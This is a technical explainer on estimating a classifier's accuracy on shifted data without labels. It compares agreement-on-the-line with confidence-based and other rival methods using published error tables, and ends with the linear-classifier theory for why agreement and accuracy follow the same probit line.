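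A short formula describes the difference between the estimators for a pool of any size. Let e_ij be the vertical distance of a pair's point above the fitted line, negative if the point is below it. The right-hand side of each pair equation is then the average of the two ALine-S estimates plus e_ij. In a least-squares fit these distances add up to zero, and solving the equations gives, on the probit scale,

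ALine-D estimate for model i = ALine-S estimate + [2/(n − 2)] × (sum of e_ij over the pairs that include model i).

A model's estimate is higher than the one from ALine-S if its points are mostly above the line, and lower if they are mostly below. With two models the formula would divide by zero, so a third is necessary.

Because the distances add up to zero, ALine-D's corrections average zero across the pool. It can therefore change the models' estimates relative to one another, but it can't fix an error that they all share. If the whole agreement line is above the accuracy line, as on CIFAR-10.2, both estimators will overestimate accuracy by about the same amount on average.

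ALine-D is right to lower the estimates for models 1 and 3 if they disagree more because they make more errors on the new data. But the fall in agreement could also be chance. With 2,000 OOD inputs, an agreement of 71% has a standard error of about one point, so a fall of two points is only two standard errors. In a pool of three models, a chance fall in one pair's agreement affects every estimate. In a pool of 15, the multiplier in the formula drops from 2 to 2/13, and the same fall would move the estimates for that pair's two models by roughly a quarter of a point.

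### How many models are enough?

Baek and colleagues tested ALine-D on randomly chosen pools of networks. Pool sizes ranged from 3 to 463 in steps of ten for CIFAR-10.1 and for CIFAR-10 with fog, and from 3 to 48 in steps of five for ImageNet-V2. They repeated each test with three random seeds and averaged the errors.

On CIFAR-10.1, the mean absolute error fell quickly as the first networks were added to the pool, then levelled off. On ImageNet-V2, it was already about 2.5 percentage points with three networks and fell further as the pool grew. With fog, it was below 1.8 points from the start, and adding networks did not reduce it. The researchers concluded that fewer than 15 models can be enough when agreement is on the line. With more models than that, much of the remaining error presumably comes from the difference between the accuracy and agreement lines, which a larger pool does not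 remove.

A small pool weakens the R² check, though. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so it can fit three points fairly well by chance. If the coordinates of three points are independent draws from a normal distribution, R² reaches 0.95 about one time in seven. With 15 models there are 105 points, and a high R² is much less likely to occur by chance. Each model appears in 14 of those points, so they carry less information than 105 independent measurements would.

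A developer who cares about only one model can add it to a pool of existing ones. In one experiment, Baek and colleagues trained a single 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and pooled it with 29 pretrained networks from the collection of Miller and colleagues. The existing models have to predict the same classes as the new one and differ from one another in the right way, regardless of how many there are.

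The pool can also be made up of checkpoints saved while training the model, since agreement between checkpoints falls on the line too. When Baek and colleagues tested this with checkpoints of an 18-layer network, ALine-D estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 with a mean absolute error of 2.19 points. With checkpoints of a 50-layer network saved after every pass through ImageNet, the error on ImageNet-V2 was 3.61 points.

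These errors are nearly twice as large as those for pools of independently trained networks, which were about 1.1 and 2.1 points. But checkpoints require only storage space, whereas a pool requires training each network separately. The developer has to save the checkpoints during training, because someone who receives only the finished network has none to compare.

### Sampling error near 0% and 100%

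All the rates come from finite samples, so they have sampling error, and the probit transform changes the size of that error. For a rate p measured on N inputs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. But the transform stretches the scale near both ends enough to reverse this pattern, so the standard error of the transformed rate is smallest at 50% and grows towards the ends. The next table shows the result for 2,000 inputs.

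| Rate | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.028 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.047 |
| 99% | 0.22 | 0.083 |
| 99.9% | 0.07 | 0.210 |

By symmetry, a rate of 1% has the same standard errors as a rate of 99%. At exactly 0% or 100% the probit is infinite, so no line can be fitted. Two nearly identical models, such as neighbouring checkpoints from late in training, can have an agreement rate of 100%. If they agree on all 2,000 inputs, the usual 95% confidence interval for their true agreement runs from 99.8% to 100%, or from 2.9 to infinity on the probit scale.

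Least squares gives every pair the same weight, even if its point is noisy. Pairs with very high agreement are at the end of the line, where they have the most influence on its slope, and they are also the least precisely measured. A user can leave these pairs out or give them less weight, but the published versions of ALine do neither.

For more ordinary rates, fairly small samples seem to be enough. Kim and colleagues tested how the estimates changed with less ID data, drawing ten random subsets of each size. For adapted networks on altered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, 5% of the ID data gave estimation errors close to those with 50%. With only 1% of the ID data, ALine still had lower errors than the rival methods on the other three groups of shifts, including the tissue patches.

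### Scores other than accuracy

The procedure also works for tasks where an answer can be partly right, such as reading comprehension scored by F1. If the model's answer has m words, the correct answer has n, and they share k, the score is 2k/(m + n). For example, "small red kettle" scores 2 × 2/(3 + 2) = 0.8 when the correct answer is "red kettle".

To measure agreement, Baek and colleagues scored each model's answer against the other model's answer instead of the correct one, then averaged the two scores. Averaging matters only for scores that treat the two sides differently. Word overlap between single answers is the same in both directions. The other steps stay the same, except that the average F1 score on labelled ID questions replaces ID accuracy.

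*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* defines agreement more generally, as any measure that compares a prediction with a label, applied to two predictions instead. The researchers used this definition for accuracy, F1 and exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the correct one. For the 99 language models tested on Wikipedia passages and then on Amazon reviews, ALine-D's estimates of F1 were off by an average of 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1.

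### Choosing a model without an estimate

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which of several models will do best on the new data. If the models' accuracies fall on a rising line, the model with the highest ID accuracy will also do best on the new data, and the agreement points are needed only to check that there is a line. Choosing a model requires weaker assumptions than estimating its accuracy, because the choice is still right if the accuracy and agreement lines have different slopes.

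ALine-S ranks models in the same order as ID accuracy when the slope is positive, so it gives no additional help in choosing between them. ALine-D can reverse the order of two models with similar ID accuracies if one of them agrees with the rest of the pool unusually often on the OOD data.

Kim and colleagues tested how well ID accuracy selects among networks adapted with TENT, which updates a network on unlabelled test inputs to make its predictions more confident. They varied one setting at a time, such as the architecture or the number of inputs processed together, and compared the OOD accuracy of the selected network with that of the best one. On altered CIFAR-10 images, the selected network was within 0.8 points of the best for all five settings. On the tissue patches, it was within 1.4 points for all four.

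Selection went badly wrong in one case, picking a network 9.7 points less accurate than the best. The researchers were varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and testing on altered ImageNet images. Networks adapted with very small learning rates did not fall on the same line as the others, so their ID accuracies could not be compared with the others'.

ID accuracy is also not enough to choose between candidates that follow different lines. Kim and colleagues compared five adaptation methods, each with its own slope and intercept, so a network with lower ID accuracy could have higher OOD accuracy. They therefore fitted a line for each method and used it to estimate the OOD accuracy of the network selected for that method. On altered CIFAR-10 images, ranking the methods by these estimates gave the same order as ranking them by true OOD accuracy.

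## How close do the estimates come, and do other label-free methods do better?

Baek and colleagues tested ALine-D on eight shifts with strong agreement lines. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the shift. But ALine needs a pool of models, while several other methods need only one.

### How the rivals work

A neural network classifier gives every class a probability and predicts the class with the highest one. That highest probability is the network's confidence. The simplest rival, average confidence, takes the mean confidence on the OOD data as the accuracy estimate. This would work if confidence matched accuracy, but *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) reports that it is usually too high. That paper's own method, difference of confidences, uses only the change in confidence. It starts from the ID accuracy and subtracts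 the amount by which average confidence falls between the ID and OOD data. (The appendix by Baek and colleagues prints this formula with the two averages swapped, which would raise the estimate when confidence falls.)

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID inputs below it equals the network's ID error rate, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD inputs above it. In their tests, a version that replaces confidence with entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, usually did slightly better.

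Suppose a network has an ID accuracy of 90% and an average confidence of 94% on ID data and 88% on OOD data. Average confidence gives an estimate of 88%, and difference of confidences gives 90 − (94 − 88) = 84%. If 10% of the ID inputs and 19% of the OOD inputs are below the ATC threshold, ATC gives 81%.

All three methods work better after temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on labelled ID data.

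Naive agreement takes the OOD agreement of two networks as the estimate of their accuracy. Projection norm, from Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, involves further training:

1. Record the network's predictions on the OOD inputs.
2. Go back to the pretrained weights from which the network started, and train a new copy on those predictions as if they were labels.
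3. Train a second copy on an equal number of ID training examples.
4. Measure the distance between the weights of the two copies.

A larger distance should mean a higher OOD error rate, but the distance is not itself an error rate.

| Method | Models needed | Labelled ID data | Extra training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | One | Only for temperature scaling | None | Accuracy |
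| Difference of confidences | One | Yes | None | Accuracy |
| ATC | One | Yes | None | Accuracy |
| Naive agreement | Two | No | A second network | Accuracy |
| Projection norm | One, with its starting weights | For the second copy | A new copy for each OOD set | Distance |
| ALine | Three or more | Yes | Other networks, unless the user has them or saved checkpoints | Accuracy |

### Errors where the line holds

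The next table gives the mean absolute errors (MAE), in percentage points, that Baek and colleagues reported for the eight shifts. For the confidence methods, they used the better of the results with and without temperature scaling.

| OOD data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Difference of confidences | Naive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
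| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered colour saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.51 | 4.14 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 8.69 |

ALine-D has the lowest error on six of the eight shifts. Its average error across all eight is 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for ATC and 5.7 for naive agreement. Most of its lead over ATC comes from the cell images. Without them, the two averages are nearly equal, at 1.65 and 1.72. The 0.1-point difference between ALine-D and ATC on CIFAR-10.1 is too small to matter in practice, because a single network's accuracy measured on about 2,000 images has a standard error of 0.8 points.

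ALine's advantage over naive agreement is much clearer. Both methods count how often models make the same prediction, but ALine also corrects for the gap between agreement and accuracy. On the satellite images, this correction reduces the estimation error from 9.0 points to 1.3.

ATC does better than ALine on ImageNet-V2, with an error of 1.14 points against 2.06. At an ID rate of 80%, the agreement line for this shift is 2.0 points above the accuracy line, and this gap could account for nearly all of ALine's error. A gap of 4.4 points on CIFAR-10.2 could also account for ALine-D's error of 3.9 there. ATC does not use the agreement line, so the gap does not affect it, but its error on CIFAR-10.2 is larger than ALine-D's.

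Two of the published ImageNet-V2 figures are probably mistakes. The error for average confidence, left out of the table, is 66.2 points, compared with 2.0 to 8.2 on the other seven shifts. A network with 80% ID accuracy gets about 69% of the ImageNet-V2 images right, so an error of 66 points would put its average confidence near zero. If confidence were near zero on both datasets, difference of confidences would predict no loss of accuracy, and its error would be the whole loss of about 11 points, close to the published 11.5. A scaling mistake in the confidences would explain both figures but barely affect ATC, which depends mainly on the order of the confidences. On natural shifts from ImageNet, Garg and colleagues measured errors of about 6 points for both average confidence and difference of confidences.

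On the two shifts without a useful line, the tissue patches and the wildlife pictures, no method had an average error below 4.4 points.

### Why ATC errs on weak models

Call an answer confident if it is above ATC's threshold and hesitant if it is below. ATC counts every confident answer as right and every hesitant answer as wrong, so

ATC estimate − true accuracy = share of confident wrong answers − share of hesitant right answers.

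ATC's threshold makes the share of confident wrong answers equal to the share of hesitant right answers on the ID data, but the two shares can differ on the OOD data. If a network gives confident wrong answers to 15% of the OOD inputs and hesitant right answers to 5%, ATC overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points. A network with low OOD accuracy gives many wrong answers, some of them confident, and few right answers that could offset those confident errors.

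Yu, Yang and colleagues tested a 50-layer network on altered CIFAR-100 images. They found that ATC and average confidence estimated its error rate well when the true rate was below 40%, but often underestimated higher rates. Baek and colleagues also found that ATC was inaccurate for networks with low OOD accuracy.

Temperature scaling on ID data does not solve the problem. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from 15 pretrained networks to recognise types of white blood cell. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.4 percentage points on data from the same source and 35 points on data from three other sources. Temperature scaling only reduced the latter gap to 32 points.

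ALine does not use confidence, so a confident mistake lowers a network's agreement with the others as much as a low-confidence one, provided the others don't make the same mistake. ALine also estimates the slope from the whole pool, in which weak pairs follow the same line as strong ones. Baek and colleagues found ALine-D's estimates equally accurate for weak and strong networks.

ATC can still be exactly right under some shifts. Garg and colleagues analysed a two-class problem with one feature that always indicates the right class and another that usually does. All of the classifier's mistakes and low-confidence answers are on inputs where the second feature indicates the wrong class. If such inputs become more common, the numbers of mistakes and low-confidence answers grow in proportion, and the old threshold still gives the right accuracy. But if the values of the reliable feature also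 move closer to the boundary between the classes, the two numbers can stop growing in proportion, and ATC then overestimates accuracy.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can be right for every kind of shift. Suppose the inputs from classes A and B form two overlapping clouds, equally common in the ID data. In the OOD data, 80% of the inputs come from A's cloud and 20% from B's. One explanation is that class A has become more common, and each class looks the same as before. Another is that inputs in the region of A's cloud have become more common, and the odds of each class at any given point are unchanged. At a point halfway between the clouds, A is four times as likely as B under the first explanation, but the two are equally likely under the second. A classifier's accuracy therefore depends on which explanation is true, even though the unlabelled data are the same under both.

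A user who knows which case applies can weight the labelled ID examples to resemble the OOD data and measure accuracy on the weighted set. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes a reweighting method that had much lower errors than competing methods when tested with linear models on natural shifts.

### Projection norm and the cost of a score

Yu, Yang and colleagues measured how well a straight line fits the relationship between projection norm and true error rate across many OOD sets. On altered CIFAR-100 images, R² averaged 0.972 over three architectures for projection norm, compared with 0.939 for ATC and 0.928 for naive agreement. On a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the corresponding figures were 0.603, 0.522 and 0.409.

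Baek and colleagues compared projection norm with ALine-D by testing an 18-layer network on altered CIFAR-10 images, with 29 other networks in ALine's pool. R² was 0.974 for ALine-D and 0.973 for projection norm. This difference is negligible, because projection norm's R² on this task ranged from 0.962 to 0.985 in the original experiments, depending on how long the copies were trained. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the OOD sets, was 0.995 for ALine-D and 0.98 for projection norm.

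Projection norm also needs a fairly large sample. On altered CIFAR-100 images, its R² fell from 0.942 with 1,000 inputs to 0.903 with 500 and 0.466 with 100.

To turn the distance into an accuracy, a user has to fit a line to some OOD sets with labels. The user can make these sets by artificially altering labelled ID images, in the hope that the same line holds for the real shift. Garg and colleagues tested this approach with difference of confidences. They fitted a line on shifted images of familiar subgroups within each class, then applied it to new subgroups. Fitting the line reduced the average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without this step.

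### Ranking many models on one dataset

*ODP-Bench*, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2025, compares ten methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It leaves out projection norm and other methods that require extra training. For each dataset, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. This correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how far an estimate is from the true accuracy, and a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points could still score 1.

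The next table, calculated from the benchmark's results, covers the four best methods and two others for comparison. The researchers called a method effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

| Method | Average rank correlation | Datasets on which it was effective |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.68 | 19 of 29 |
| Agreement | 0.67 | 20 of 29 |
| COTT | 0.59 | 18 of 29 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.51 | 15 of 27 |
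| Nuclear norm | 0.46 | 7 of 29 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.26 | 5 of 29 |

COTT measures how far the network's predicted probabilities on the OOD data are from the class frequencies in the ID data, then applies a threshold similar to ATC's. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly.

ATC and agreement perform similarly overall but do well on different datasets. Agreement is better on ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects from unusual angles (0.97 against 0.79), and on PACS (0.91 against 0.71). ATC is better on DomainNet, which covers six image styles (0.84 against 0.43), and on the satellite images (0.96 against 0.86). Both are weak on the three datasets whose test sets contain only a subgroup that contradicts a misleading pattern in the training data.

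Tests on artificially altered images overstate how well most methods work. Nine of the ten methods were effective on altered CIFAR-10 images, but only four were effective on the closely related CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Earlier studies relied heavily on such alterations, which make up three of the eight shifts in the 2022 table.

It is unclear whether the benchmark's agreement scores come from ALine or from naive agreement. Its list of methods describes the method as agreement on the line, but its discussion of results attributes the method's success to the equality between agreement and accuracy that Jiang and colleagues studied. The results also leave out the simplest ranking, by ID accuracy, so they don't show how much any of the methods adds to it.

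The benchmark shows that agreement can rank models well where calibration fails. Yu and colleagues found that calibration was poor on both the cell images and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. It was much worse on the cell images, yet agreement ranked the models better on them, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.93 on ImageNet-R. Kirsch and Gal's earlier plots were consistent with this.

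### Confidence and variety

Deng, Tu and colleagues (*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, 2025) distinguish between comparing one model's accuracy on several datasets and ranking several models on one dataset. They compared 12 scores on both tasks, but left out scores based on agreement because they wanted methods that work with a single ready-made network.

On average, the nuclear norm did best on both tasks. It is the sum of the singular values of a table of the network's probabilities, with a row for each input and a column for each class. The singular values measure how much the table varies in independent directions. Dividing the sum by its largest possible value gives a score of at most 1, which is higher when the network is confident and when its predictions are spread across the classes. With four inputs and two classes, the score is 0.5 if the network gives both classes a probability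 of 50% for every input, 0.71 if it is certain that all four inputs belong to the same class, and 1 if it is certain that two inputs belong to one class and two to the other.

For comparing datasets, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.984 with true accuracy, compared with 0.891 for ATC. For ranking models, the average rank correlation was 0.883 for the nuclear norm and 0.760 for ATC. ATC was slightly better at ranking models on ImageNet shifts but much worse on three harder shifts, including the tissue patches and the wildlife pictures.

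These results seem to contradict *ODP-Bench*, where the nuclear norm did poorly. On ImageNet-V2, Deng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 for the nuclear norm, while *ODP-Bench* reports 0.26. Both studies report 0.99 for ATC. The studies used different collections of networks, and a network's typical confidence depends on how it was trained. ATC adjusts for this by setting a separate threshold for each network from its ID accuracy. The nuclear norm makes no such adjustment, which probably explains why its results depend more on the collection.

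Rewarding variety also causes errors when some classes really are rare. If all four inputs in the example belong to the same class, a perfect network scores only 0.71. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Sharma and Tapadiva found a similar problem with the entropy of the average prediction, which also rewards variety. It was an almost perfect guide to the best network when cell types were equally common. With realistic proportions, the network it chose scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best one on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight.

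Sharma and Tapadiva also compared entropy with agreement on the line, and found no reliable way to choose a network without labels. ID performance was a poor guide too. On the most strongly shifted source, its rank correlation with OOD performance was only 0.27.

ATC may work better for rare classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a test on artificially shifted heart images from only the two rarest classes. The average error was 15.1 points for average confidence, 14.4 for difference of confidences and 3.2 for ATC. Adjusting each class separately reduced the error for difference of confidences to 5.1 points but barely changed the error for ATC.

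### Evidence from another kind of model

A network's own outputs may be misleading when the data shift, so Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a second model, CLIP, in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. CLIP was trained on a broad collection of captioned images and can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. Their method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's probabilities to be about as sharp as the network's, then averages the two sets for each input, giving more weight to the more confident model. Finally, it scores how well the network's probabilities match this average and applies a threshold set on ID data, as ATC does.

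The average error over 18 groups of tests was 6.5 points for FRAP, 6.7 for COTT, 8.5 for ATC, 10.5 for projection norm and 14.9 for naive agreement. FRAP had the lowest error in only six of the groups. On the satellite images, ATC's error was 2.3 points and FRAP's was 3.4.

CLIP's predictions seem to help. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random probabilities, the average error rose to 8.1 points, close to ATC's. But treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an even larger error of 10.3 points.

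Errors from different studies are not directly comparable. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found an error of more than 12 points for ATC, while Garg and colleagues had found about 3. Li and colleagues included checkpoints from different stages of training, so they probably tested more weak networks, for which ATC tends to fail. They did not test ALine, so we can't tell from their results whether FRAP or COTT would beat it. Naive agreement did poorly, but ALine improves on it too much for that result to settle the question.

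### Which method for which task

ALine-D is the best choice for estimating accuracy if the user has a dozen or more suitable networks and their agreements fall on a tight line. On average it is only slightly more accurate than ATC, but it handles weak networks better. It also provides a check that ATC lacks, since a low R² is a sign that the estimate may be wrong. With only one network and no saved checkpoints, ATC with temperature scaling is the natural choice, especially if the network is likely to remain fairly accurate. FRAP is worth trying for everyday photographs, because CLIP can probably recognize their classes.

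For choosing among models, ID accuracy is enough when the models lie close to the agreement line. Otherwise, ATC and agreement have the best record across many datasets, but either can fail badly on a particular one. The nuclear norm is riskier when the networks were trained very differently. It is better suited to comparing one network's accuracy on several datasets, as long as the classes are about equally common. Projection norm also suits that task if the user has the compute to train a new copy of the network for each dataset.

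Similar estimates from two methods are less reassuring when the methods tend to make the same errors. Yu, Yang and colleagues fitted a line from each method's score to the true error rate on altered CIFAR-100 images, then compared the residuals. The residuals of naive agreement and ATC had a correlation of 0.84, so the two methods mostly erred on the same datasets and in the same direction. For naive agreement and projection norm, the correlation was 0.05.

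## Why would agreement and accuracy follow the same line?

ALine's estimates are right only if the agreement line and the accuracy line coincide. Baek and colleagues observed this match in 2022 but left the explanation to future work. Much of the theory since then concerns linear classifiers that separate two classes, a problem simple enough to solve with algebra. In this setting, many shifts put accuracy exactly on a line, but agreement follows the same line only if the classifiers resemble one another to the right degree.

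### An exact line for accuracy

Suppose two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common, and the inputs in each class form a normally distributed cloud. The clouds have the same size and shape, and their centres are at μ and −μ, where μ has one number for each of the d input features. The matrix Σ describes the clouds' shape (how much they spread in each direction), and the number σ sets their overall size. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight from a list w and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

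For inputs from class +1, the score has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖Σ^½w‖, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The classifier is right when the score is above zero, so

accuracy = Φ( w·μ / (σ‖Σ^½w‖) ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which undoes the probit transform. Class −1 gives the same result by symmetry. The probit of the accuracy is therefore the fraction in the brackets, the number of standard deviations between the average score and zero.

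Miller and colleagues used this model to show how an exact accuracy line can arise. In a scale shift, the class means are α times as far from zero and the spread is γ times as large, but the direction of μ and the shape Σ stay the same. The fraction then changes by a factor of α/γ, whatever the weights are:

probit(OOD accuracy) = m × probit(ID accuracy), with m = α/γ.

Every linear classifier lies exactly on this line, however it was trained. With m = 0.5, an accuracy of 97.7% (a probit of 2) falls to 84.1%, and an accuracy of 84.1% falls to 69.1%. In this model, the probit transform straightens the trend because the scores are normally distributed.

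The line has no intercept, because a classifier at 50% stays at 50%. Real accuracy lines do have intercepts, but those for the CIFAR-10 shifts also pass close to the chance point, where a classifier guesses at random both before and after the shift. With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time, and a shift should leave a guesser at 10%. Extending the four fitted accuracy lines from the 2022 study down to an ID accuracy of 10% gives OOD accuracies between 9.7% and 10.3%. The agreement lines give 8.8% to 10.6% at an ID agreement of 10%, which is how often two independent guessers agree. If both lines have to pass through the chance point, they will have the same intercept whenever they have the same slope, so the main question is why the slopes match.

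Miller and colleagues also allowed the class means to move in a new, randomly chosen direction. The accuracies then fall near the line but not exactly on it, because the move raises accuracy for some classifiers and lowers it for others. The effect on a classifier depends on how closely its weights align with the new direction. With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowing it. If the classes move in the new direction by one standard deviation of the shifted clouds, then with 95% probability a classifier is within 0.27 probit units of the line for 100 features, and within 0.027 for 10,000.

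This argument applies to classifiers trained only on ID data, because their weights can't depend on the new direction. In a simulation with 100,000 features, logistic and ridge regression followed the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests did too, although the theorem does not cover them.

### Why agreement scales differently

In their 2025 theory paper, Baek and colleagues asked whether agreement follows the same line under a scale shift. Take two classifiers with weights w₁ and w₂, and divide each one's scores by their standard deviation. Within class +1, the two scores then have means u₁ and u₂, which are the probits of the classifiers' accuracies. Their correlation is

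ρ = (w₁·Σw₂) / (‖Σ^½w₁‖ ‖Σ^½w₂‖).

Baek and colleagues call ρ the similarity score. It is 1 if the classifiers' scores rise and fall together perfectly within a class, 0 if they vary independently, and −1 if one always rises as the other falls. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = P(both scores above zero) + P(both scores below zero).

Each term is a probability from a bivariate normal distribution, the joint distribution of two correlated normal variables, and depends on u₁, u₂ and ρ. A scale shift multiplies u₁ and u₂ by m but leaves ρ unchanged, because Σ stays the same and σ does not appear in the formula for ρ. Accuracy depends only on a quantity that the shift multiplies by m, but agreement also depends on ρ.

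Two classifiers at chance level show the problem most clearly. With u₁ = u₂ = 0, the formula reduces to

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Multiplying zero by m still gives zero, so the agreement is the same before and after the shift. But for the agreement to stay on the line, its probit must shrink by a factor of m. Both can be true only if the probit is zero, which means the agreement is 50% and the similarity score is 0.

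With ρ = 0.5, arcsin(ρ) is π/6 and the two classifiers agree on 66.7% of inputs, a probit of 0.43. If m = 0.5, the line gives an OOD probit of 0.215, or 58.5% agreement. The actual OOD agreement is still 66.7%, so the pair lies about 0.22 above the line on the probit scale.

A similarity score of 0 causes the opposite error when the classifiers are better than chance. Two classifiers with 84.1% ID accuracy and independent errors agree on 0.841² + 0.159² = 73.3% of inputs. With m = 0.5, their accuracies fall to 69.1% and their agreement falls to 57.3%, below the 62.2% given by the line.

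Agreement therefore has two parts, one of which falls too slowly and the other too fast. For classifiers that are only slightly better than chance and only slightly similar, an approximation separates them:

ID agreement ≈ 1/2 + (ρ + u₁u₂)/π,

OOD agreement ≈ 1/2 + (ρ + m²u₁u₂)/π.

The part of agreement that comes from similarity does not shrink under the shift. The part that comes from accuracy is multiplied by m², because both classifiers get worse. Near 50%, agreement follows the line if its excess over one half is multiplied by m. Setting ρ + m²u₁u₂ equal to m(ρ + u₁u₂) gives ρ = m × u₁u₂. At this value, the similarity part shrinks too little and the accuracy part shrinks too much by the same amount, so the two errors cancel. The similarity required therefore increases with the classifiers' accuracy, starting from zero at chance level.

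### The range of similarity that works

The approximation fails for stronger classifiers, and the exact condition has no simple formula. Baek and colleagues searched numerically for combinations of u₁, u₂ and ρ that put OOD agreement within 0.05 of the line on the probit scale. This tolerance is about two percentage points when agreement is near 50% and half a point when it is near 95%. The next table gives ranges calculated from the agreement formula for pairs of equally accurate classifiers.

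| m | OOD accuracy of a classifier with 84% ID accuracy | Range of ρ if both have 50% ID accuracy | Range of ρ if both have 84% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 79% | −0.31 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 69% | −0.12 to 0.12 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 58% | −0.08 to 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.20 |

When the shift is small, accuracy and agreement fall only a little, so a wide range of similarity between the two classifiers is compatible with the line. As the shift grows, this range narrows and, for the better classifiers, moves towards 0. A large shift brings both classifiers close to chance, where almost all of their agreement beyond 50% comes from their similarity. To stay on the line, their agreement must also fall nearly to 50%, so they can have little similarity.

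Baek and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the matching region, which says that ρ should be within a certain margin of 0.3 × u₁u₂ × (√m − 0.2). The formula shows the general pattern but is too rough for calculation. For two classifiers with 84% ID accuracy and m = 0.5, it allows similarity scores from 0.04 to 0.26, but at 0.04 the pair misses the line by about 0.11. A more complicated formula in the paper's appendix gives an ideal score of 0.26 for this pair, close to the 0.27 from direct calculation.

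### Why partly trained classifiers fall inside it

Nothing so far explains why a pool of real classifiers would have similarity scores in the right range. Baek and colleagues' answer is that training starts from random weights and moves towards the best possible classifier. If it stops early, some of the random start remains. They represented a partly trained classifier as a mixture,

w = a × (best classifier) + b × (random direction), with a² + b² = 1.

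The best classifier and the random direction both have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. When a = 0 the classifier is untrained, and when a = 1 it is the best one possible. The paper calls a pool of such mixtures a convex collection.

The calculation is shortest when the clouds are round, so that Σ has no effect. Write u* for the probit of the best classifier's ID accuracy. The random direction contributes nothing to accuracy, so a mixture's own probit is u = a × u*. For two mixtures with random directions ε₁ and ε₂,

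ρ = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂(ε₁·ε₂).

In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, and ε₁·ε₂ is typically about 1/√(d − 1). That is 0.045 with 500 features. Leaving out this small term and replacing each a by u/u* gives

ρ ≈ u₁u₂ / u*².

The similarity score is therefore proportional to u₁u₂, the same form that made the two errors cancel. Chance-level mixtures have a similarity score near 0, and more accurate ones are more similar because they share more of the best classifier. The rest of each mixture is unrelated noise, so their accuracies nearly determine how often they agree.

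In the paper's simulations, the best classifier had an ID accuracy of 97.7%, or u* = 2. Two mixtures with 84% accuracy then have a similarity score of about 0.25, which is within the table's ranges for m = 0.8 and m = 0.5 but above the range for m = 0.2. Baek and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole pool with 500 features and round clouds, where similarity scores mostly fell in the matching region for m between 0.4 and 0.9, but outside it at 0.2.

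At m = 0.5, the pair with 84% accuracy agrees on about 77% of the ID inputs and 64% of the OOD inputs. The accuracy line also gives 64% OOD for 77% ID, so the pair's agreement is on that line. This holds even though agreement is well below accuracy on both sets, as it was for most pairs of networks in the 2022 study.

Real training does not follow a straight path from the random start to the best classifier, so the researchers checked this simplification by training logistic classifiers with gradient descent from random starting weights. The trained classifiers' similarity scores were distributed like those of the mixtures, and their agreement also followed the accuracy line.

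The agreement and accuracy lines did not match for the linear models in the 2022 study. This may be because methods such as logistic and ridge regression, when run to completion, usually reach the same solution from any starting point, so a random start would add no independent noise to the trained model.

### Three conditions

Under a scale shift, the accuracy line is exact for any linear classifiers. The agreement line needs more:

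- **The best possible classifier has to be strong.** If it is weak, a mixture needs a large share of it to reach a given accuracy, and any two mixtures with that accuracy will be too similar.
- **The shift has to be moderate.** As m approaches 0, the range of suitable similarity scores becomes so narrow that most pairs fall outside it.
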